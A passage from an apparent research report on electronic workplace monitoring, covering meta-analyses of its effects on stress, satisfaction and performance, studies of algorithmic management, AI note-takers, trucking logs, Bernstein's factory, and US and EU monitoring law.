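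| Stress | With feedback | .27 (.21 to .33), 4 samples | Without feedback | −.02 (−.15 to .11), 11 samples |
| Satisfaction | With feedback | −.31 (−.40 to −.22), 2 samples | Without feedback | −.10 (−.25 to .06), 5 samples |
| Satisfaction | With performance targets | −.25 (−.41 to −.08), 2 samples | Without targets | −.08 (−.25 to .10), 5 samples |

The intervals with and without performance targets overlap a great deal, so the figures don't establish that targets make monitoring less satisfying. The two samples with targets contained only about 120 people in total. Targets made no clear difference to stress either (.04 with them and −.01 without).

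Overlapping intervals don't prove that two groups are the same, though. The intervals for stress in field and laboratory studies just touch at .10, but a rough calculation suggests that the difference is real. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about .033 and .054. The standard error of the difference is then

√(.033² + .054²) ≈ .063,

and the interval for the difference is .16 ± 1.96 × .063, or about .04 to .28. The same calculation for performance targets gives an interval from −.41 to .07, which includes zero.

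Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects of monitoring. In one experiment they cite, students put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. Participants in such experiments have no promotion at stake, so monitoring probably causes them less stress than it causes employees at work.

But the field studies may also overestimate the effect. Nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments, while nearly all the field studies compared existing groups or asked employees about monitoring and stress in the same questionnaire. As with trust, such comparisons can mislead, for instance if employers monitor stressful jobs more closely. The laboratory studies are better at separating cause from effect, and they find no average effect on stress. A five-minute task can't rule out harm from years of monitoring,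 but the difference between .00 and .16 should not be attributed entirely to the artificiality of laboratories.

The same problem affects the comparison between monitoring with and without feedback. For stress, the two intervals are far apart, but all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. For satisfaction, all five samples without feedback came from laboratories and both samples with feedback came from workplaces. The comparison may therefore show little more than the difference between laboratories and workplaces.

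Siegel and colleagues suggest that feedback from monitoring systems may not help employees much, for example if it only tells them how much work they have done. But these figures don't establish that it is kinder for an employer to keep people's data from them. The researchers call the results of these comparisons tentative. They also found too few studies of developmental monitoring to test whether it causes less stress or dissatisfaction than monitoring meant to keep up performance.

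### The larger meta-analysis

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, pooled 94 samples with a total of 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but monitored people were more stressed, whatever the features of the monitoring. Attitudes were better where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

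A 2020 draft of the analysis, Ravid, White and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, gives detailed figures for a smaller set of 73 samples and 17,512 people. The correlation between surveillance and stress was .19 (interval .15 to .23), compared with .11 in Siegel and colleagues' analysis. The difference is partly due to the draft's correction for imprecise questionnaires, which tend to make relationships look weaker. The uncorrected figure was .17.

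The finding that monitoring is stressful whatever its features is less certain for some kinds of monitoring. In the draft, the correlation with stress was .15 for monitoring to assess performance or prevent losses, .16 for administrative or safety monitoring, and .19 for monitoring without a stated purpose. The interval for administrative or safety monitoring ran from −.04 to .37, so that kind might not be stressful at all. Developmental monitoring, which is designed to help employees, is the kind most likely to be an exception, but none of the draft's studies of it measured stress.

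The two teams also disagree about how consistent the relationship is. According to the draft, 80 percent of the true correlations with stress lie between .15 and .23, which would make extra stress nearly universal. Siegel and colleagues' estimate of the spread implies a range from about −.12 to .34, which would make workplaces without extra stress more common. The teams chose their studies differently and combined multiple results from one study in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement.

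Employees' attitudes were more closely related to how employers monitored them than to whether they did. Monitoring had almost no relationship with job satisfaction in the draft (−.02). Among monitored people, more transparent monitoring was associated with higher satisfaction (.38) and perceived fairness (.22). Employees with some control over how and when they were monitored also considered the monitoring fairer (.26). More invasive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes (−.17) and, in six samples, worse performance (−.22, interval −.42 to −.01).

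Ravid and colleagues found only two studies of transparency and stress, too few to pool, so the pooled results don't show whether explaining the monitoring makes it less stressful. Employees may think a well-explained system is fair and still find it tiring to work under. In the scenario experiment with German knowledge workers described earlier, people reacted worse when they could see the managers' whole dashboard.

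The draft and the published article differ on performance. In the draft, monitored people did slightly better at their main tasks (.11, with an interval from .03 to .19). The benefit seemed to depend on the purpose of the monitoring, as it was largest for administrative and safety monitoring (.20) and absent when no purpose was stated (−.05). The published analysis, which included 21 more samples, found no evidence of an overall improvement. Because the average changed this much between versions, it is not a firm basis for buying monitoring software or for ruling out a small benefit in some jobs.

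Neither set of results includes an average for trust. Siegel and colleagues mention trust among the outcomes that earlier studies measured, but they pooled only the four in the table because researchers had studied the others less often. The attitudes in Ravid and colleagues' draft are fairness, satisfaction, commitment, privacy invasion, autonomy and support. The draft lists employees' perceptions of management among the topics that still need research.

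Fairness and support are related to trust, but they aren't measures of it. An employee may consider a monitoring policy fair because it applies to everyone and still be unwilling to tell her manager about a mistake. The figures for support are also too uncertain to be useful. Monitored people felt slightly *more* supported on average (.22), but the interval ran from −.32 to .76.

### Why performance might not improve

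An earlier meta-analysis of monitoring as a way of giving feedback was more favourable to employers, finding that more monitoring went with better performance (Carroll, 2006). Siegel and colleagues found only a weak relationship in the six samples where the system gave feedback (.05, with an interval from −.02 to .11).

A field study in *The Invisible Eye* also found that the quality of employees' calls was better when less time passed between assessments. The study compared more frequent with less frequent monitoring, so an employer that already monitors calls might learn something from it that the averages don't show. But the assessors were judging call quality, so employees could have improved it at the expense of something nobody assessed.

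In the review *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) reached much the same conclusion as the meta-analyses. Monitoring appears neither to improve nor to reduce performance, and it is associated with slightly more strain and slightly worse attitudes to the job.

One possible reason is habit. König told Scientific American that workers may briefly do better under monitoring but tend to return to their normal routines. In his review, he cites growing evidence that even police body cameras don't significantly change how officers or the public behave in the long term.

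In long-running systems, people may well work harder at first and then get used to being monitored. That can't be the main reason for the average of zero in Siegel and colleagues' analysis, because three-quarters of the samples that measured performance came from laboratories, where participants hardly had time to get used to it. If people work harder at first, these short experiments should have shown a benefit, but their average was −.03.

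König's other explanation is that monitoring has opposite effects that cancel out, which statisticians call suppression. Suppose a clerk processes 40 insurance claims a day. When her employer starts timing her, she wastes less time, which is worth four extra claims. But she also becomes tense and checks every entry twice, which costs her four claims. She still processes 40 a day:

40 + 4 − 4 = 40

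Researchers who recorded only the clerk's output would conclude that monitoring had no effect. Monitored clerks would process four more claims than unmonitored clerks who were equally tense, but four fewer than unmonitored clerks who wasted the same amount of time. An employer that could keep the clerk from wasting time without making her tense would get 44 claims from her.

In this example both effects occur in the same person. Opposite effects in different people can also produce an average of zero, as in Kala and Lyons's experiment with freelancers, and so can monitoring that affects no one. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they measure the steps in between, such as tension and wasted time, and few have done so.

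A study of lorry drivers suggests that monitoring can improve performance on one measure while worsening it on another. According to Scientific American, electronically monitored drivers were less likely to exceed the daily limits on driving hours but more likely to crash.

### Pressure, autonomy and privacy in Canada

The clearest evidence for suppression concerns job satisfaction. Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2024), in *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move*, analysed a national sample of 3,508 Canadian workers in all kinds of jobs. They asked about workers' overall perception of surveillance, so the results can't be broken down by type of monitoring, such as keystroke loggers or badge readers.

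Workers who perceived more surveillance also reported more work pressure, less autonomy and more privacy violations. All three were associated with greater psychological distress and lower job satisfaction. Once the researchers accounted for these three factors, surveillance had no further link with distress. This fits Karasek's theory, with privacy violations added as a source of strain.

Surveillance had two opposing relationships with job satisfaction. It was associated with lower satisfaction through the three stressors, but among workers with the same pressure, autonomy and privacy, those who perceived more surveillance were more satisfied. These relationships offset each other, so a survey that asked only about surveillance and satisfaction could have missed both.

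It isn't clear what the benefit is. Perhaps some workers feel safer with a record that can clear them of an unfair complaint, like the employee at Council Delta whose team leader used performance data in her defence. The comparison could also be misleading, because someone who perceives a lot of surveillance but still has plenty of freedom and little pressure may have an unusually good manager. If so, the manager could be the reason that person is satisfied, and more surveillance wouldn't help other workers.

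Autonomy also mattered in *Digital Monitoring and Job Satisfaction* (Meyer, Schröder and Abendroth, 2026), a study of large German organisations. Automatic storage of work data and the feeling of constant surveillance were both associated with lower job satisfaction, the feeling more strongly. Autonomy, appreciation from supervisors and stress appeared to account for much of the difference in satisfaction, and autonomy mattered most. Employers who install monitoring but let people organise their own work might therefore avoid much of the dissatisfaction, though a survey can't confirm that.

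### Old evidence and newer systems

Half the studies in Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and the oldest is from 1986. Most took place in call centres or laboratories, often with students or clerical workers, and the average participant was 29 years old. Call-centre work is highly standardised, and employers can count calls without much dispute because each has a beginning and an end. It is harder to agree on what to count in the 13 hours a week that Marta spends in meetings. Researchers have also lacked a validated measure of how much monitoring people experience, and many have made up their own.

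Several newer studies examine algorithmic management in a wider range of jobs. In *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026) analysed telephone interviews with 27,242 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland. The interviewers asked workers whether their organisation used digital devices to monitor them personally, allocate their tasks or shifts automatically, or have third parties rate their performance. They also asked about health problems that work had caused or made worse.

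Workers who reported digital monitoring had 11 percent higher odds of stress, depression or anxiety, with an interval from 4 to 19 percent. If 28 percent of workers have a problem, 11 percent higher odds would raise that share to about 30 percent. Monitoring was the only one of the three practices with a clear link to every health problem in the study, from headaches to accidents.

This result takes into account time pressure, lack of autonomy, harassment, abuse from customers and poor cooperation. If monitoring causes some of the time pressure, the 11 percent figure leaves out part of its harm. The remaining link might reflect fear of evaluation or loss of privacy, which the survey didn't measure. It might also reflect differences between jobs, since the survey had only one yes-or-no question on each source of stress and sorted employers into ten broad sectors. The link with accidents makes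 differences between jobs a more plausible explanation, because closely monitored jobs may be more dangerous.

Studies of workers under heavy algorithmic management find much larger differences. Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 978 drivers and warehouse workers in Sweden in 2024 for *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*. Severe psychological distress was about twice as common among those with the most algorithmic management as among those with little or none (confidence interval 1.5 to 3 times), after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics.

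Only 84 people were in the most heavily managed group. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which may have drawn more responses from workers who were angry about being directed by an app. The researchers didn't adjust for workload or time pressure, so part of the difference may come from the pace of logistics work. Their scale combined monitoring with automated instructions, shift scheduling and dismissals, which few office workers experience together.

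In the United States, more intensive productivity monitoring is associated with more anxiety, a need to work at unsafe speeds and a higher likelihood of serious injury, according to LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You*. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth attributes negative health effects to monitoring used to discipline or punish workers. This fits the idea that fear of evaluation causes strain, but employers may also discipline people more in workplaces that are already unhealthy.

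Almost none of this research tests AI that reads messages or summarises meetings. The interviews that Müller and colleagues analysed took place in spring 2022, before generative AI reached most offices. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of AI at work published up to March 2026, which were too different to combine into an average. Workers monitored or controlled by AI reported more burnout or related strain, but this evidence came from observational studies, such as a survey of 953 delivery riders in China. Another survey, of 475 gig workers, found that algorithmic control was associated with burnout and, through burnout, with poorer service. This indirect link was weaker where the control was more transparent, which is some evidence that transparency may help with strain as well as attitudes.

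AI that assists people was generally associated with less burnout, and the evidence includes three randomised studies. In one, 66 healthcare practitioners used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Their exhaustion and disengagement fell by an average of 0.44 points (interval 0.25 to 0.62). In a larger study without a comparison group, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 52 to 39 percent after they started using a scribe.

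A scribe captures what a doctor says at least as thoroughly as a meeting transcript captures what Marta says, so being recorded need not increase people's overall burnout. But the scribe also saved the doctors paperwork, and the studies did not test how doctors would feel if the hospital searched the notes to assess them.

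## How monitoring changes what people say and do at work

Monitoring can change how employees behave even when it doesn't make them feel more stressed. For example, a doctor who is glad to have an AI scribe may still stop thinking aloud in front of it. If enough people in an organisation change in the same way, newcomers copy them and the change becomes part of the organisation's culture, meaning its shared habits of speaking up, helping, experimenting and following rules. Most researchers have studied individuals or small groups, so the evidence that monitoring changes behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that it changes culture.

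### Speaking on the record

A transcript can carry a remark from a meeting to people who weren't there, perhaps months later and without the tone of voice that made it a joke. In a survey of 1,000 full-time professionals by Software Finder, a software-comparison site, nearly three in ten said they had skipped a meeting because they trusted an AI summary to fill the gap. *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) describes another hazard, which is that AI note-takers can keep listening after some participants have left the call.

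Monitoring probably affects what people say at work, but the evidence is thin. In *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025* (2025), a survey by the vendor Fellow.ai, 84 percent of users said they change how they speak when an AI note-taker is present. They may be holding back criticism, or they may be pronouncing names clearly or repeating a deadline so that the software catches it. In Software Finder's survey, only 15 percent said they felt uncomfortable in meetings where AI takes notes.

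Another vendor, Read AI, makes the opposite claim, that AI helps people speak up. According to its *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026), women speak 9 percent more than men, relative to their share of participants, when AI is present. Because this figure compares women with men, crediting the software would also require knowing how much women spoke in similar meetings without it.

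Independent studies are smaller and also rely on self-reports. *AutoMeet* (2025), a paper by researchers who had built a tool that writes meeting minutes, surveyed 41 people in automotive engineering. Most said they would agree to a recording if promised that it would be deleted after processing and never used for anything else. The average answer was 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). Asked for reasons against recording, 12 people mentioned personal or confidential data, four feared deliberate misuse, and four said that recording inhibits open discussion and blocks creative ideas.

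Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann (2023), in *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools*, interviewed 50 American, Chinese and German employees about software that analyses recorded meetings. They identified a tension, in that the software might either reduce or enhance psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without suffering for it. Marta, the hypothetical analyst, might keep quiet about a doubtful forecast if her manager could search for the remark later. She might also speak more freely if a record would stop a colleague from shouting at her or denying what he had promised.

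None of these studies compared what people actually said in recorded and unrecorded meetings. A researcher could give one member of each team a piece of bad news about a project, record the meetings of a randomly chosen half of the teams, and count how often that person shared the news. Until someone runs such a test in real workplaces, it is reasonable to suspect that transcripts reduce candour, but not to estimate by how much.

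Whether people know they are being recorded may also matter. A July 2026 survey of 500 employed Americans, reported by the television station KEYT, indicated that people are not always asked for permission before an AI note-taker joins. Someone who doesn't know about the recorder can't speak more cautiously because of it, but after finding out once, she may treat every later call as recorded.

### Keeping knowledge back

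Employees can also stay silent about how they do their work. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) examines a reason that hardly existed before generative AI: an employer can use records of people's work to train software that does the same work. The researchers showed 1,039 employed Americans one of two videos about what AI can do at work, only one of which mentioned that employers can train AI on data from monitoring their staff.

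People who saw the version about training data said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade monitoring. Among participants who had useful information in personal email, chats or their own AI prompts, those who saw this version were about 6 percent less willing to share any of it with their employer.

These are statements of intention, but a later version of the research also tested a choice with money at stake. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 971 people could earn a $10 bonus by sharing the survey answers they had already given. Of those who had learned that such data can train AI, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. Survey answers are very different from a salesperson's knowledge of her clients, though, and nobody's job depended on the decision.

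Cullen and colleagues argue that withholding knowledge can be rational. Suppose Marta could earn a €200 bonus this year by writing down a method she knows. If her employer could then use it to train software that weakened her bargaining position and cost her €1,000 in the next pay round, she would be better off keeping it to herself. If all workers reason this way, they learn less from one another and the software is worse too. In Cullen and colleagues' model, the loss can be so large that the employer would gain by promising never to train AI on its workers' data.

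People may be protective of their conversations whether an AI or other people will use them. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), knowledge workers considered which materials they would share for reuse, either by an AI system or by other people. They most often named conversations as unsuitable, including 5 of the 30 people asked about sharing with an AI and 6 of the 31 asked about sharing with other people. One participant called conversations "more unpredictable and less controlled" than finished work. Another worried that readers would take them out of context.

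### Working for the measure

Monitoring can shift effort towards whatever the software counts. Suppose Tom, Marta's colleague, answers customers' questions, and an easy one takes him 15 minutes and a hard one an hour. In eight hours he can close 32 easy questions or eight hard ones. If his manager looks only at the number closed, Tom will look four times as productive on a day when he leaves the hard ones to someone else, even though he works all day in both cases. If several people do this, customers with hard questions wait, and the colleagues who answer them look slow.

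Tom could also improve his figures without doing more work, for instance by replying "looking into it" within a minute of every message. Ethical Systems describes constantly monitored employees as always "onstage", unable to stop performing, and cites research linking this kind of surface acting to lower well-being and job satisfaction.

Generative AI makes it easier to look busy, because it can write the long, prompt and courteous emails that used to require some attention. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an analysis of 1,250 interviews about AI at work, distinguishes people who rewrite AI drafts to sound like themselves from people who send them unedited. Neither a count of messages nor the five minutes that Microsoft's software allots to each sent email reflects this difference.

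### The truck drivers

American trucking is a good test of what happens when an authority closely measures one thing. Drivers may drive for no more than 11 hours a day, within a 14-hour window. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, federal law required nearly all semi-trucks to carry electronic devices that log the hours automatically. The government had estimated that this would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

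*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small haulage firms, most of which had to install truck monitoring devices by law, with large firms that had used them for years. Any other change during the study period should have affected both groups. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, the data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018, and the comparison group was eight large firms.

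With the devices, firms with a single truck had 43 percent fewer violations of the limits on working hours, which was the intended effect. But they also had 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely.

Pay is a likely reason. Many drivers earn by the mile, according to the trade publication FreightWaves. For example, a driver who used to drive for 12 hours at 55 miles an hour, but logged only 11 hours, covered 660 miles. If she now drives only 11 hours, she has to average 60 miles an hour to earn the same money. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, a criminology term for when stricter enforcement against one offence leads people to commit another.

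Journalists have often reported that the monitored drivers crashed more, and the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking put the increase at 9 percent for firms with two to 20 trucks. The published paper's abstract states more cautiously that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms, "and may have increased". The evidence is stronger for the lack of improvement than for an increase in crashes.

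The study is weak evidence about trust. The government imposed the monitoring, and the driver of a firm's only truck is often its owner, so many of these drivers had no manager to resent for distrusting them. But the result suggests that strictly measuring one thing while still pressing workers to deliver another can be enough to shift their effort, even when nobody feels distrusted.

Many offices have both. If a company sets a target for reducing after-hours email without changing workloads, Marta can write her messages at ten in the evening and schedule them for eight the next morning. Recorded after-hours email falls, but she still works in the evening. The size of the effect among truck drivers can't be applied to offices, though, because most office workers earn a salary that doesn't rise with each extra mile or email, and few of them could endanger strangers by hurrying.

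### Breaking rules

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) argue in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* that monitoring can increase the rule-breaking that employers often install it to prevent. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored were substantially more likely than the others to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. Like the small pooled correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, this difference might only mean that employers monitor people who already break rules.

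Thiel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with another 200 American employees. They warned half of them about electronic monitoring, then gave everyone some tasks and an opportunity to cheat. Those who believed they were under surveillance were more likely to cheat.

A simple theory of deterrence predicts the opposite. Thiel and colleagues attribute their result to a weakened sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that whoever ran the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, and less likely to take responsibility themselves. An employee might half-consciously assume that catching mistakes is now someone else's job. People who think this way feel less bound by their own moral standards.

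The effect depended on how fairly participants felt they had been treated. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether they received the promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. In the call-centre experiment by Nagin and colleagues, employees' response to weaker monitoring was also related to how they felt their employer treated them.

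The experiment, published in full in *Stripped of agency* (2023), is good evidence that surveillance can weaken people's sense of responsibility. It is less useful for predicting how many employees in a given office will start stealing, because an employer who breaks a promise about pay is an extreme case, and cheating a researcher once is easier than cheating a manager one sees every day.

### Doing favours for the employer

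*The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees’ Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023), a longer field study of office workers at a Portuguese software company, examined what happened when the employer began to monitor internet use. Cyberloafing is using the internet at work for private purposes. Organisational citizenship behaviour is helpful conduct that nobody is paid for, such as praising the company to outsiders or protecting its property.

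At first, monitoring reduced cyberloafing, because employees worried about punishment and their privacy. The improvement lasted about a month, according to Culverhouse's *Discipline Employees for Wasting Time Online?* (2024), an article from the University of Alabama's business school. Employees had probably realised that no serious punishment was coming. They also became less helpful to the company, and were still less helpful than before four months after the monitoring began.

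So the benefit faded and the drawback remained, at least for those four months. In trucking, by contrast, stricter enforcement strengthened the intended effect. EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) reports that the worst violations of the hours limits fell by roughly 36 percent soon after the law took effect, and by more than half once inspectors enforced it strictly. At the software company, punishing people might have reduced goodwill even further. The researchers suggest the milder step of sending employees a weekly record of their own internet use so that they can correct it themselves.

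The study covered one company, and the researchers did not assign employees to monitoring entirely at random. But it measured the same kinds of behaviour over several months in a real office, which most research on this subject has not done.

### Hiding better methods in a factory

Monitoring can also discourage people from trying new ways of working. Ethical Systems cites experiments in which people under surveillance were less creative and worse at solving problems. The best-known study of the question, *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), took place in a mobile phone factory in southern China. Bernstein calls the company Precision.

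Precision's managers had made everything as visible as possible. They could see across production lines as long as football fields, hat colours showed everyone's role, and whiteboards displayed each line's hourly output. To find out how the workers behaved, Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary recruits, and only three senior managers at the plant knew who they were. Over 11 working days, the students gathered about 800 hours of observations, which they dictated to Bernstein during their breaks.

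Fellow workers soon taught the students two ways of doing each job. They used the official method whenever a manager or customer came near, and otherwise relied on "little tricks" that made the work faster or easier. For example, the rules required workers to peel off bar-code stickers one at a time, attach them to the phones' circuit boards, and then scan them. When nobody was looking, they scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, which one student judged at least four times faster. Bernstein saw output fall when managers were watching, because people went back to the official method.

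The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so their tricks gained them no money. They hid the tricks because explaining an improvement was difficult and risky. They repeated one set of tasks 2,400 times a shift and had no data to convince an engineer, and managers scolded people who departed from the rules. The suggestion boxes stayed empty. The measures were also unreliable. One worker regularly wrote on the whiteboard that the line had made 240 phones in the past hour without checking the count on the computer. Managers complained if the figure missed the target, and the line made up any shortfall by the end of the day.

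Bernstein then ran a five-month field experiment in which curtains hid some of the lines from managers' view. Output on those lines rose and stayed higher. Bernstein attributes the gain to privacy, which let workers experiment, solve problems on the spot and concentrate.

The curtains gave workers privacy as a group. They could still see one another and share what they discovered, and the company could still count the phones they made. The closest equivalent in an office would be a manager who sees what a team delivers but not its members' screens, drafts and chats. Many employers are moving the other way. *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein's review of research on observation, describes a shift from observing what organisations achieve to observing the detailed activities of individuals within them.

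Privacy would probably help less where workers have no better method to hide, or where the official method prevents accidents. Some of Precision's workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves to work faster. They thought they didn't need the gloves for their tasks, but workers can be wrong about that.

### Giving up useful advice from AI

Workers at Precision could hide a good method until the manager left, but when software records every step, people may stop using the method. Almog (2025) found this in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a study of 450 American freelancers hired through Upwork.

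The freelancers sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as cat, oven or truck. After each choice they saw an AI's answer, and if it differed from theirs they could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time. A human resources specialist would then score each freelancer, and a good score improved the chance of a second job at double the pay.

For a third of the freelancers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the freelancers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be if they did the same job again with the AI's help.

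| | Reliance on AI hidden | Reliance on AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer (share of all photographs) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Freelancers who beat the AI's own 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Freelancers whose reliance on the AI was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate. They also didn't get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They did about as well as if they had ignored some of its advice at random.

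Almog's model explains how this can happen even when people want to be accurate. Let p be a freelancer's confidence in her own answer and κ the chance that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects to lose points for relying on AI, she switches only when

p ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the expected penalty, measured in units of accuracy. Almog could estimate a penalty by asking returning freelancers to score one another, with their pay depending on how accurate their eventual partner was. They took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance, and added about one for each percentage point of accuracy. Someone who expected that treatment, and took the AI to be right 85 percent of the time, would switch only if she was less than 49 percent sure of her own answer (0.85 − 0.36). If she was 60 percent sure, she would keep an answer that was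 considerably more likely to be wrong.

The freelancers mainly feared that heavy reliance on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. Telling them that the specialist had been assured of their good track record did not help, and some said it only raised the standard they had to meet. Their fear of a penalty had some basis. Across 13 studies with 4,956 participants, *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found that people consistently paid workers less if those workers had used AI.

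Some offices may now press employees to use AI rather than avoid it. Microsoft gives managers figures on how much their teams use its AI assistant, and a manager who has paid for it may want those figures to be high. In Almog's model, this preference makes λ negative, which lowers the freelancer's accuracy, as an evaluator's dislike of AI also does. If λ were −0.05, she would drop an answer she was 88 percent sure of for an AI answer with an 85 percent chance of being right.

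### When records protect people

Employees sometimes want a record of their work. Johnathan Williams, a manager for the Love's chain in Wyoming, told Cowboy State Daily (*Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires*, 2022) that monitoring gives a sense of security, because other records can prove he was at work if the time clock fails to register him. He had also seen heavy-handed monitoring provoke passive-aggressive behaviour that was hard to catch.

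Records can also help employees with more serious problems. Saved messages may be the only evidence an employee has that a colleague harassed her. The history of a shared document can show that Marta wrote the analysis Tom presented as his own. Workload figures can support an employee's claim that she has too much to do, as they did for the communications assistant at Council Delta. How much these records protect employees depends on who can open them. If only managers can search the messages, an employee harassed by her manager gains little.

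Monitoring can also prevent wrongdoing. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that it has reduced theft by restaurant workers. They suggest it works best when it targets one kind of misconduct and has an immediate consequence, as when shop assistants know they will lose their jobs if a camera catches them stealing. Broad monitoring of how people spend their day has neither feature.

The trucking study provides field evidence that monitoring can have a protective effect, even though its overall result is disappointing. Limits on driving hours exist to keep exhausted people off the road, and drivers at small firms broke them much less often once the log was hard to falsify. Such a log may also help a driver refuse a customer who wants a delivery that night. The benefit would be clearer if drivers could stop on time without losing pay, because they would have less reason to speed.

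### From individual reactions to a culture

A change in individuals does not translate directly into a change in an organisation. Suppose eight people in a meeting all know that a project is in trouble, and each would mention it with a probability of 30 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them speaks is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94 percent.

If a transcript makes each person only 10 percent likely to speak, a two-thirds drop, the chance that the group hears the news falls only to 57 percent (1 − 0.9⁸). If only one person knows about the trouble, the group's chance of hearing about it falls by the full two-thirds. The chance could fall even further if people wait for someone else to speak first, because one person's silence then keeps others silent.

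To show a change in culture, researchers would have to measure such habits across many teams, before and after monitoring began, and continue until newcomers had time to pick them up. Few researchers have tried this. Thiel and colleagues, like Almog, studied people working alone for a short time. Jiang and colleagues followed one company for months, but the fall in helpful behaviour might reflect many separate grievances rather than a new norm about what the company deserves.

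Bernstein's factory comes closest to showing that close observation leads workers to develop shared habits of hiding what they do. Fellow workers taught the students to hide the tricks almost as soon as they arrived, junior supervisors warned the lines when an inspector was coming, and one line leader described keeping "one eye closed and one eye open". Output rose when curtains made these habits unnecessary. But Bernstein did not see the factory before it became so open. Researchers had described American factory workers hiding their methods from managers since the 1930s, so some of Precision's workers might have done the same under much lighter observation.

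## What the law requires of employers who monitor

Employees can seldom check whether an employer keeps its promises about their data, so enforceable rights may be worth more to them. These rights depend on where people work. Some laws only require employers to tell employees that they are monitored. Others limit how employers may use the data, how much they may collect, or which decisions software may make alone. A few give employees a collective say or ban certain practices. Employees in Frankfurt have most of these protections, while those in New York have little more than a right to be told about monitoring.

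### Employers' reasons for monitoring

The law requires some monitoring. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that employers must have a system for measuring each worker's daily hours, because workers could not otherwise enforce the limits on working time. Investment firms in the EU must record calls and messages about clients' orders and keep them for at least five years. American brokers have similar duties. In December 2021 the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay US regulators $200 million after it had kept no record of business discussions its staff held on WhatsApp and other personal channels.

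Employers also monitor for security. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, regard "insider threats" as the proper target of workplace surveillance. An insider threat is a person with authorised access who damages or leaks an organisation's information, usually by mistake. Gelman and colleagues cite a figure from DTEX, which sells software for detecting such threats, that 15 percent of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property.

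This is a good reason to log large downloads by someone who has just resigned, but not to count the emails Marta, the hypothetical analyst, sends in the evening. Gelman and colleagues warn that collecting too much data can even weaken security, because numerous trivial alerts hide the important ones.

### Notice

US federal law leaves employers largely free to monitor their own systems. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits intercepting other people's communications, but it allows interception if one participant consents, and it has broad exceptions for businesses and for whoever provides the email service. Private accounts have more protection. Gelman and colleagues describe a New York case in which an employer broke federal law by opening an employee's personal email accounts, and the court would not let it use the emails as evidence.

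No general federal law requires private employers to tell their staff about monitoring, but several states do. Since May 2022, private employers in New York who monitor phone calls, email or internet use must give new employees written notice, have them acknowledge it, and post a copy where staff can see it. The penalty is $500 for a first violation and rises to $3,000 for a third. Connecticut and Delaware also have notice laws. Maine's law, enacted in 2026, goes further by requiring employers to disclose surveillance during job interviews and allowing employees to refuse access to their personal accounts.

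A New York employer can give employees the same standard notice whether it counts log-ins or uses AI to read every message. The notice only has to warn that monitoring may take place at any time and by any lawful means. Employees would learn from it that they should be careful, but not who reads the results or what the employer does with them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires employers to explain what they use personal data for, who receives it and how long they keep it. Employees can also demand a copy of their own data, a right that Uber drivers have used to defend their interests at work. The European Commission has proposed changes to the regulation. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the changes would weaken the data protection rights of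 every worker in the EU.

### A limited purpose

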